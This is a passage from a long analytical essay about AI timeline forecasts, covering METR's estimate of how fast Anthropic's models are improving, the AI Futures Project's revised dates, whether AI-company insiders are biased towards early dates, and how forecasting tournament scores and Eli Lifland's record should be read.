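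Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which includes its internal models. AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Adding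 other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a rather slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more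 ideas.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The AECI trend and its many variants are public, so readers can partly judge the twofold figure, but not the 80%. Ajeya Cotra, who debated Kokotajlo in 2023 and now works at METR, did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she noted that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration had been redacted.

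METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

### The revision of 10 November 2026

The AI Futures Project responded within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's two estimates together to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Eighty per cent of a doubling gives about the same figure if the percentage applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 into roughly 1.2 and 2.4.

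The authors had not expected this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had revised their forecasts less than three months earlier, in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and had said they were somewhat more confident because their modelling and evidence had improved. Even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave a probability below 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The authors calculated that the real world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure.

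Speeding up overall progress by this much takes far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra explains why for the simpler case in which AI doubles the overall pace. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output requires labour to become nine times as productive. Cotra's range for algorithms is two to three times as fast, which gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guessed that the present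 labour speed-up might have to be around ten times.

In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, all the authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would exist before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest influence on the change. This time they compared several methods instead of relying on the AI Futures Model alone.

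| Method | What it is based on | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | The new, faster pace continues but does not speed up further | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reports of how much faster AI makes people work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | Each extra point now speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
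| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI keeps improving its own software without needing more computing power | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The authors got the filtered result by leaving the model unchanged and discarding every simulated future that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The February date therefore comes from futures that were very unlikely under the model, and a model that was wrong about 2026 may not be right about what follows. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures that reached 1.7. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

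Most of the methods in the table also depend on figures that came from inside an AI company, mainly Anthropic, and reached the authors through METR, company publications or employees' own reports. A good forecaster has to know how to use such figures, but anyone else could get them on the same day.

### What the authors could have known earlier

The revision is the best available evidence that current inside information can matter a great deal to a forecast. METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic, and its report changed the authors' dates by about a year even though it left out most of the evidence. The revision is also evidence against relying on Kokotajlo's former job. His two years at OpenAI did not enable him to anticipate what METR learned, which concerned models that did not exist when he resigned, at a company where he had never worked.

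Outsiders had some warning that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic had said publicly that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated in July 2026 that coding agents alone must have more than doubled its researchers' productivity, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that so many people were surprised, noting that about six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that people with private information had been loudly saying that AI was close.

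Mowshowitz has a point, because the project had heard such claims and discounted them. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up from Mythos, a model the company had not released to the public. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the true figure was closer to 1.6 and that the AI Futures team had a similar estimate. They had good reason to be sceptical, since METR had found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely, though its author would have radically shortened his timelines if he had believed it. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold speed-up in informal Slack polls. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but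 Cotra noted that the figure was close to her own rough estimate of ten.

Kokotajlo's estimates were close to those of well-connected people at Redwood Research, although having worked at an AI company might be expected to help him judge how far to trust what its employees say. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. They may have been right to discount the employees' reports in the spring, with the big change coming later, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

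Anthropic's managers knew more than the company published, but not a great deal more. In its August 2026 public risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was plausible. METR discussed the difference in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, where it argued that models from mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

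The delay between the private estimate and METR's publication was therefore about as long as Shlegeris had guessed. Someone in late August 2026 who could see 2.5 months ahead would have seen METR's findings of 5 November and perhaps the revision that followed. His estimate of the delay can be right even though the findings published at the end of it moved the project's forecast by about a year.

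## Whether people at AI companies expect AI too soon

If working at an AI company puts someone only a few months ahead of a well-connected outsider, that lead can hardly explain why insiders expect AGI years sooner than everyone else. At least three other things could explain it. Many insiders own shares that rise in value when investors believe AGI is near. They work with colleagues who expect it soon, and may come to agree with them. Or they may have already expected it soon and taken the job because of it, since someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away has less reason to join a company set up to build it.

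Insiders' better information is a reason to move towards their dates, while their financial interests and the influence of colleagues are reasons to discount those dates. Self-selection could be a reason for either, because the companies may have attracted the people who saw earliest where AI was heading, or simply enthusiasts.

The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to collect the same people's forecasts before, during and after their time at an AI company, and then compare their forecasts with what happens.

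| Explanation | On joining | After leaving | When the date arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Forecast moves, in either direction | Stays put until the information goes stale | More accurate than outsiders |
| Financial interest | Moves earlier, especially in public | Moves later once the person has sold the shares | Too early |
| Colleagues' outlook | Moves earlier over some months, without new facts to justify it | Drifts back | Too early, unless the colleagues are right |
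| Self-selection | Already early, hardly moves | Hardly moves | Could be right or wrong |

Few people have left a record this complete. The other evidence comes from surveys that compare groups at a single point in time and public predictions whose dates have passed.

### Company leaders, company staff and everyone else

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Every month it asks the same people for forecasts about AI. In November 2025 it published results from the first three rounds, in which it surveyed 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It compared their answers with four company leaders' public statements.

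| Leader | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and maybe smarter than all people by 2027 or 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
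| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something like AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

The leaders were far more bullish than the panel's median expert. In May 2025, for example, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, well below the 6.8% that the past trend implied.

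The institute later corrected one of the figures in this comparison. It had given experts three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But it had asked the experts to forecast what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Critics pointed out that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. That still suggests that most experts did not expect what Amodei described,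 but the figure can't be converted into a probability and compared with his.

The gap between leaders and experts may also be partly due to how each group gave its views. The experts answered researchers' carefully worded questions, while the leaders spoke to the public in interviews and posts. Journalists are also more likely to repeat the leaders' bolder remarks.

The experts' occupations made almost no difference to their forecasts. The institute compared the four groups two at a time on every question where one answer clearly implied faster progress than another, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers broadly expect the same future, though individuals within each group disagree. If money or colleagues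 pulled the whole industry towards early dates, these comparisons should have shown some sign of it.

However, only 20 of the 76 industry professionals worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 had expected faster progress than all of the other 56, the group's median would have moved only to about the 70th percentile of those 56. A realistic difference would have moved the median much less, and the institute could easily have missed it. So the result is good evidence about the AI industry in general, but weak evidence about the companies where Kokotajlo and the people he talks to have worked.

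A later survey has the same weakness. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the American public about AI and the economy. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%. This time the survey also asked for the probability of rapid progress. The median was 15% among industry and policy people together, 10% among economists and 19% among the public. Only 27 people from the industry took part, although the researchers sent more than 2,000 invitations. In February 2026 they gave a shorter version of the survey to the LEAP panel, where the median was 23% among industry and policy people, 20% among economists and 15% among computer scientists. This may mean that people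 close to the companies think rapid progress is slightly more likely, but the 23% figure combines industry staff with policy researchers.

Kokotajlo has the opposite impression of company staff. He told 80,000 Hours that company leaders' statements may contain a lot of marketing, but that many of their researchers believe them. He knows those researchers and the institute surveyed few of them, so he could be right. But he mostly hears from people he knows, who probably think more like him than their colleagues do. Nobody has shown that staff at the leading companies are biased towards early dates, or even that they expect AGI much earlier than other specialists do.

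### What happened to the predictions

Predicting that AI will arrive sooner than everyone else expects is not a bias if the prediction turns out to be right. By late 2026, enough forecast dates had passed for a first comparison between insiders and outsiders, and the outsiders' forecasts had done badly.

The baseline is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at the top AI conferences. One question asked when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. He also writes that by October AI had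 solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey sample included some company staff, who publish at the same conferences, but it was much broader than the staff of a few leading companies.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. If so, the typical researcher expected even slower progress than the surveys suggest, and underestimated it by more.

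Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that AI researchers had underestimated progress, that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more, and that for the most part only company leaders had been too optimistic, "and only a little". His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

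Whether that is a small error depends on how the delay grows with the length of the forecast. If leaders' predictions come true up to a year late, a prediction of AGI in three years suggests it will take three to four. If things take up to three times as long as leaders say, AGI could take nine. Todd's rule is consistent with both possibilities because it comes from short forecasts. The difference matters a lot for AGI, which most of the leaders placed several years ahead.

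AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, is much less favorable. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 predictions, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Three of the four misses were company leaders' predictions about 2025. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's much older claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete.

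The two scorecards conflict less than they seem to. The website counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. The website also picks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be bolder than the medians the same leaders would give if asked. Three of the four misses are about AI taking over people's work, and the one success is about solving hard problems in a test. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Five predictions are too few to prove it, but the leaders seem to have been better at forecasting what AI could do than how soon it would change workplaces. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had much the same pattern.

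Another way to detect bias is to see which way people revise their forecasts. Amodei said on a podcast in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away. In January 2025 he again said two to three years, so his date had slipped by well over a year. Academic researchers moved their dates earlier. In 2023 their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than their 2022 median. The LEAP panel has also moved towards the leaders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts in April and May 2026 expected a bigger impact from AI than they had nine months before. If one group keeps moving its date later and the other keeps moving it earlier, the right date is probably somewhere in between, and on the evidence so far it is nearer to the leaders' date.

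So company leaders do have a bias towards early dates, though a smaller one than the researchers' bias towards late dates. It is much harder to show that money causes it. According to a report from the news agency AFP in Fortune (2025), such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. That gives every company leader a motive, but Altman, who gave an earlier date than Hassabis, owned no shares in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). He could still gain from the company's success in other ways. The AFP report also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who denied that anyone would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, although Meta was spending heavily on them. People who start companies to build AGI also have to believe that it is possible fairly soon, so they would probably have predicted early dates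 before they had any shares to protect.

### The argument that *AI 2027* is OpenAI's sales pitch

In August 2025 the blogger SE Gyges published a long attack on *AI 2027* that applies these doubts to Kokotajlo. Gyges argues that the scenario is, in effect, the story OpenAI tells its investors. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and was trying to raise another $40 billion. Gyges calculated that it would run out of money within about five years unless it raised more or changed course, and that selling more ChatGPT subscriptions would not prevent this. In Gyges's view, the company therefore needs people to believe that its research will soon produce something vastly more profitable. In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain automates its own research, stays ahead of its only serious rival, a Chinese company, and is worth $8 trillion by October 2027.

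Gyges does not accuse Kokotajlo of promoting OpenAI on purpose, and calls the idea unsupportable. He argues instead that Kokotajlo was influenced by what he heard at work. A company that raises money on a belief will look for evidence in favour of it, give time to the projects that support it and make sure that everyone knows the good news. Someone who works there for two years absorbs that belief, even if he distrusts the management. As evidence, Gyges points to the scenario's uncertain assumptions, such as whether the trend in METR's time horizons will continue and whether a high score on a test of AI research means that an AI can speed up real research. He says the scenario nearly always adopts the answer that OpenAI would prefer, which would be an odd coincidence if nothing were pushing its authors that way.

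Another possible explanation for the pattern is that OpenAI and the authors both expect fast AI progress. People who expect it will tend to answer yes to both questions, wherever they have worked. Gyges concedes this, saying that the criticism would be basically the same if Kokotajlo had never worked at OpenAI, and that more people outside the company than inside it probably accept its version of events. If so, the scenario's resemblance to the pitch is not evidence that the job shaped Kokotajlo's views.

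Forecasts that sound like a sales pitch can still be accurate. Todd notes that *AI 2027* forecast revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, and that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. The figures that looked like salesmanship in 2025 were too low. However, Anthropic is a rival of OpenAI, which is awkward for anyone who reads OpenBrain as OpenAI.

Kokotajlo's defenders first point out that he resigned because he did not trust OpenAI to behave responsibly. Gyges replies that people who leave a religion usually keep most of its beliefs, and that quitting over safety proves only a disagreement about safety. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the plot of *AI 2027* than to its dates. The outcome of the story depends largely on whether the managers of one leading company listen to their safety staff. A former employee who had watched such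 arguments might well give them too much weight, though he might also have learned how they usually end.

Money is a weaker reason for suspicion. When Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, he expected to lose about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He told 80,000 Hours that the choice wasn't obvious and that he was very tempted to take the money, mainly because he could have donated it. He also said his children would have been fine either way because OpenAI paid so well. The company later dropped the policy, and he kept the equity.

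Kokotajlo may therefore have had a financial interest in OpenAI's success when he wrote *AI 2027*, as Gyges suspected. Gyges considered this very weak evidence of bias, and Kokotajlo's refusal makes it weaker, because he had already shown that he would give up the money to speak freely. He has since used that freedom to argue for delaying superintelligence until 2040, which OpenAI's investors would be unlikely to welcome.

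The best reply is that Kokotajlo already expected AGI by about 2029 when he joined OpenAI, so the company did not give him short timelines. Gyges accepts that he knew the subject well beforehand, but doubts that he already had such specific views about how a company would reach AGI. There is some sign that his colleagues influenced him, since his expected date moved earlier while he worked there and partly back after he left. But ChatGPT came out during his first year at the company, and new models arrived more slowly than he expected in 2024, so public events could explain both changes. Even if his colleagues caused all of the first shift, it was much smaller than the change he had already made before joining.

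This is only one person's record, and he kept it unusually carefully. Others who have left the companies may have been influenced more, or may still have more at stake. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho the day after he started his own company. He said that his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about what would happen to them. He still spoke openly about how little of their models' value the AI companies capture, which suggests that a person can own shares without talking them up. The shares may still affect his private estimate of when AGI will arrive, but no one could check this unless he had written down an estimate before he joined.

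## What forecasting tournaments measure

Forecasting tournaments require participants to write down estimates that outsiders can later check, which most people at AI companies have never done. Participants give a probability for each question before anyone knows the answer, and the organisers score them all by the same formula. Eli Lifland earned his reputation in these tournaments. How far his record supports his forecasts about AI depends on what the questions were about and whether accuracy over a few months carries over to forecasts years ahead.

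### How the scores work

Tournaments usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If you put 90% on an event and it happens, you score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, you score 0.81. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

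Exaggerating doesn't improve a forecaster's score on average either. Someone who believes an event has probability *p* but states *f* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*.

A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. The relative Brier score corrects for this by subtracting the typical forecaster's score on the same question, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same three questions, the typical forecaster on the site gives probabilities of 70%, 30% and 70%, and only the first event happens.

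| Question | Happened? | Ana | Ben | Crowd | Ana's Brier | Ben's Brier | Crowd's Brier | Ana's relative | Ben's relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 60% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| 3 | No | 60% | 50% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Overall | | | | | 0.14 (average) | 0.19 (average) | 0.22 (average) | −0.26 (total) | −0.10 (total) |

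Ana scores better on both measures. But if Ben had answered only the third question, his Brier score would have worsened from 0.19 to 0.25, while his relative score would have improved from −0.10 to −0.24, almost as good as Ana's. The relative score rewards finding questions that the crowd has got wrong, which is a real skill but not the same as being right about a question someone else has picked.

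The platforms Lifland used score people differently. Good Judgment Open, the public site of the forecasting firm Good Judgment, adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. On a yes/no question this doubles the figures above, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a constant 50% earns 0.5. The site also shows the median score of others who answered the same questions. INFER, which later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, ranked members by the sum of their relative Brier scores. A member who beat the crowd by 0.02 on each of a hundred questions would therefore finish ahead of one who beat it by 0.1 on each of ten.

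Metaculus, another large forecasting site, scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, with higher scores being better. This rule is much harsher on extreme mistakes, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses an infinite number of points. Metaculus also scores forecasts of dates and quantities, for which members draw a probability curve.

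### Lifland's record

Lifland listed his results, good and bad, in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), and his forecasting team, Samotsvety, has published some later ones.

| Contest | Lifland's result | Date of the result |
|---|---|---|
| INFER, all seasons together | 1st | 2022, and still in February 2024 |
| Good Judgment Open | Brier score of 0.23, against a median of 0.301 | 2022 |
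| Metaculus, overall points | 9th | 2022 |
| Metaculus Salk tournament on vaccines | 1st | September 2022 |
| Metaculus Economist 2021 tournament | 2nd | September 2022 |
| Manifold Markets (play money), by profit | 13th | 2022 |
| Forecasting AI Progress, on Metaculus | 15th | 2022 |
| Arising Intelligence 2022, on Hypermind | 70th of 146 | 2022 |

This is a strong record, and Lifland was careful not to overstate it. He made 964 forecasts on 139 questions at Good Judgment Open, about seven per question, so part of his skill was keeping up with the news. He said the gap between 0.23 and 0.301 was a bit inflated because he sometimes chose questions on which other forecasters had tipped him off that the crowd looked very wrong, as Ben does in the example. He attributed his ninth place on Metaculus to trying to answer nearly every question for about a year. By his own comparison, his forecasts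 were about as accurate as the Metaculus community's at the time each question closed.

Samotsvety lists the Good Judgment Open scores of twelve members, with the median score for the questions each one answered. Lifland's score is 76% of the median. Eight of the other eleven did better, with lower percentages, the lowest being 63%. The comparison is rough because members answered different questions, but it suggests that his first place on INFER reflects both how many questions he answered there and how well he answered them.

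Samotsvety's results on INFER were more one-sided than Lifland's own. The team then consisted of Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere. In 2020 it won with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it scored −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a group of professional forecasters the site had recruited. Some of that margin probably reflects how much the team took part, since the scores add up, but a large negative score still requires beating the crowd repeatedly.

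According to the team's account of the first season, its three members individually placed fifth, sixth and seventh in 2020. But Lifland's own entry, which the team updated in 2024, lists him first in that season and the next. The site may have recalculated its rankings in between, as it didn't settle one question from the 2021 season until September 2023.

Good Judgment awards the title Superforecaster, and Samotsvety marks eight of its sixteen members as having it, but not Lifland. Astral Codex Ten used the word in its ordinary sense, which fits him. His score at Good Judgment Open was slightly better than that of Juan Cambeiro, one of the eight, who scored 79% of the median.

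None of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project seems to have a comparable record. No one else from the project appears among Samotsvety's members, and the biographies in *AI 2027* mention a tournament ranking only for him. Kokotajlo's record consists of his essay and his public estimates. Scott Alexander used to publish and grade his own predictions every year. Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* includes a 95% chance that quarantine would lift enough for his regular Dungeons & Dragons game to resume. Such lists can show whether the things he calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, but he picked the questions himself and nobody competed against him.

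### How he did on AI

Lifland did worst in the two contests about AI. In the Hypermind contest, he and the crowd badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. He thought he had overlooked how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew them to language models, and had given too little weight to how quickly AI had mastered earlier language tests. The second error was a failure to take the outside view, which good forecasters try hard to avoid. In the Metaculus contest, he forgot to allow for seasonal patterns when he extrapolated the number of AI papers.

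After these misses, he moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI reached that standard in 2025. He also moved his median for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, to around 2050. The reasons he gave were the MATH result, second thoughts about his doubts, and "Daniel Kokotajlo's work". Kokotajlo's own median for AGI that year was between 2027 and 2029.

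In 2022, when Lifland already ranked first on INFER, he expected very powerful AI to arrive about twenty years later than Kokotajlo did. He has since moved most of the way to Kokotajlo's date. His ranking is hardly a reason to believe in short timelines, because he earned it before he held that view. It is better evidence that he notices his mistakes, works out why he made them and changes his mind, which probably improves the project's forecasts.

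His retrospective also shows that his yes/no forecasts were well calibrated, and nearly everything he had called almost certain or almost impossible turned out as he expected. His forecasts of dates and quantities were worse. The answer too often fell in a part of the range he had considered very unlikely, and he concluded that his tails were "on average, not long enough". Forecasts of when AGI will arrive could have the same problem, since they are also forecasts of dates.

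### The questions behind the scores

Most of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2022. After *AI 2027* made Lifland better known, a commenter urged him to publish an updated retrospective to make the scenario more credible.

INFER began in 2020 as Foretell, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and its questions were mostly about technology policy and relations between the United States and China. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ranked 152 people for the first season and 397 for the second. Lifland estimated that about 50 of his rivals in the second season were professional forecasters. The programme has since closed. According to its archive, the RAND Forecasting Initiative scored 298 questions over seven seasons, and 3,433 people took part.

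The site also published Lifland's relative score on each question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 56 questions for him from the first two seasons, of which 14 were about AI, including two about facial recognition. Forecasters estimated, for example, how many AI papers would appear in a given half-year, how many job adverts would require machine learning skills, and what share of news articles about AI would be about privacy. None of the 14 was about what an AI system would be able to do. The other 42 covered topics such as trade with China, the revenue of the big technology companies, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and who would sit on the Chinese Communist Party's top committee. Many questions settled within three to six months, and most within about a year and a half.

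Lifland beat the crowd on 39 of the 56 questions, and on 9 of the 14 about AI. His lead averaged about 0.05 per question in both groups. If the questions were independent, a person with no advantage would do that well less than 1% of the time. Some were near copies of each other, which weakens the result a little, and more than half of his total lead came from five questions. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the whole record. Other rankings on the site deserve less trust. On the leaderboard for the topic *Artificial Intelligence*, 11 of the top 15 people had answered only one question.

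Metaculus analysed its own AI questions and found that its members' combined forecasts clearly beat naive guesses. Critics had called the forecasts on yes/no questions near chance. Metaculus replied that reaching this conclusion requires either looking at only a small part of its questions or treating a Brier score of 0.207 as no better than a coin flip, which earns 0.25. Lower scores are better, so 0.207 does beat a coin flip, though not by much.

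AI systems are now very good at short-range questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by about 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI models have probably also matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, though this comparison extrapolates from superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024.

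### What is different about AGI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, has long argued that a good question must pass a clairvoyance test. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) explains that a person who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. INFER's questions mostly pass because they name a quantity and a closing date. "When will AGI arrive?" fails because a clairvoyant would have to ask which jobs count, how reliably the AI must do them and whether it needs a robot body. The AI Futures Project's milestones are much better, but they can depend on whether a company would rather lose its human programmers or its AI, which only its managers could say for certain.

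A single event is also weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose two people give 50% and 25% to AGI by some date, which is roughly how far apart Kokotajlo and Cotra were in 2023. They score 0.25 and 0.56 if AGI arrives by then, and 0.25 and 0.06 if it doesn't. If 25% was the right probability, the person who said 50% would still have a one in four chance of getting the better score. On fifty separate questions of the same kind, that chance would fall to about 3%. Lifland's record rests on dozens of separate questions, and nobody will ever have a comparable record for AGI.

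Forecasters of AGI get some feedback while they wait, since new test results appear every few weeks, but it is hard to know what the results imply. In 2022 Lifland wrote that he was confused about how to turn progress on a benchmark like MATH into a date for transformative AI. He was adjusting his estimate by how surprised he felt, and he suspected that very few people could do much better. The AI Futures Model is partly his answer to this problem, but he can't learn from tournaments whether the model is right.

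People have relied on Lifland's ranking for long-range questions anyway. *Eli Lifland*, an unofficial index of Alexander's blog, reproduces a passage in which Alexander contrasted the philosopher William MacAskill's 3% estimate of AI risk with the 35% given by Lifland, "a star forecaster". Lifland had not been scored on any question like that.

### How well people forecast years ahead

There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes most arguments on the question as anecdotal, with optimists listing old predictions that look prescient and pessimists listing famous failures. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to give a result.

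Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered forecasts of one to five years. Experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates when forecasting changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. Accuracy fell the further ahead people looked. Reviewers turned this into the claim that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which Tetlock had not found. He also had no evidence on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

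Economists seem to have trouble at even shorter horizons. *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (Axios, 2024) describes New York Fed research on decades of professional forecasts, which were fairly accurate for the near term but overconfident about outcomes a year or two ahead.

A small part of Tetlock's original project covered much longer periods. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged which countries would have their borders redrawn or lose territory to a secession. By 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score all of these forecasts. They counted people as specialists if the subject was central to their professional work. In the table below, a false alarm is a forecast above 50% for something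 that did not happen.

| | Share of cases in which a change happened within 25 years | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score | Specialists' false alarms | Other forecasters' false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
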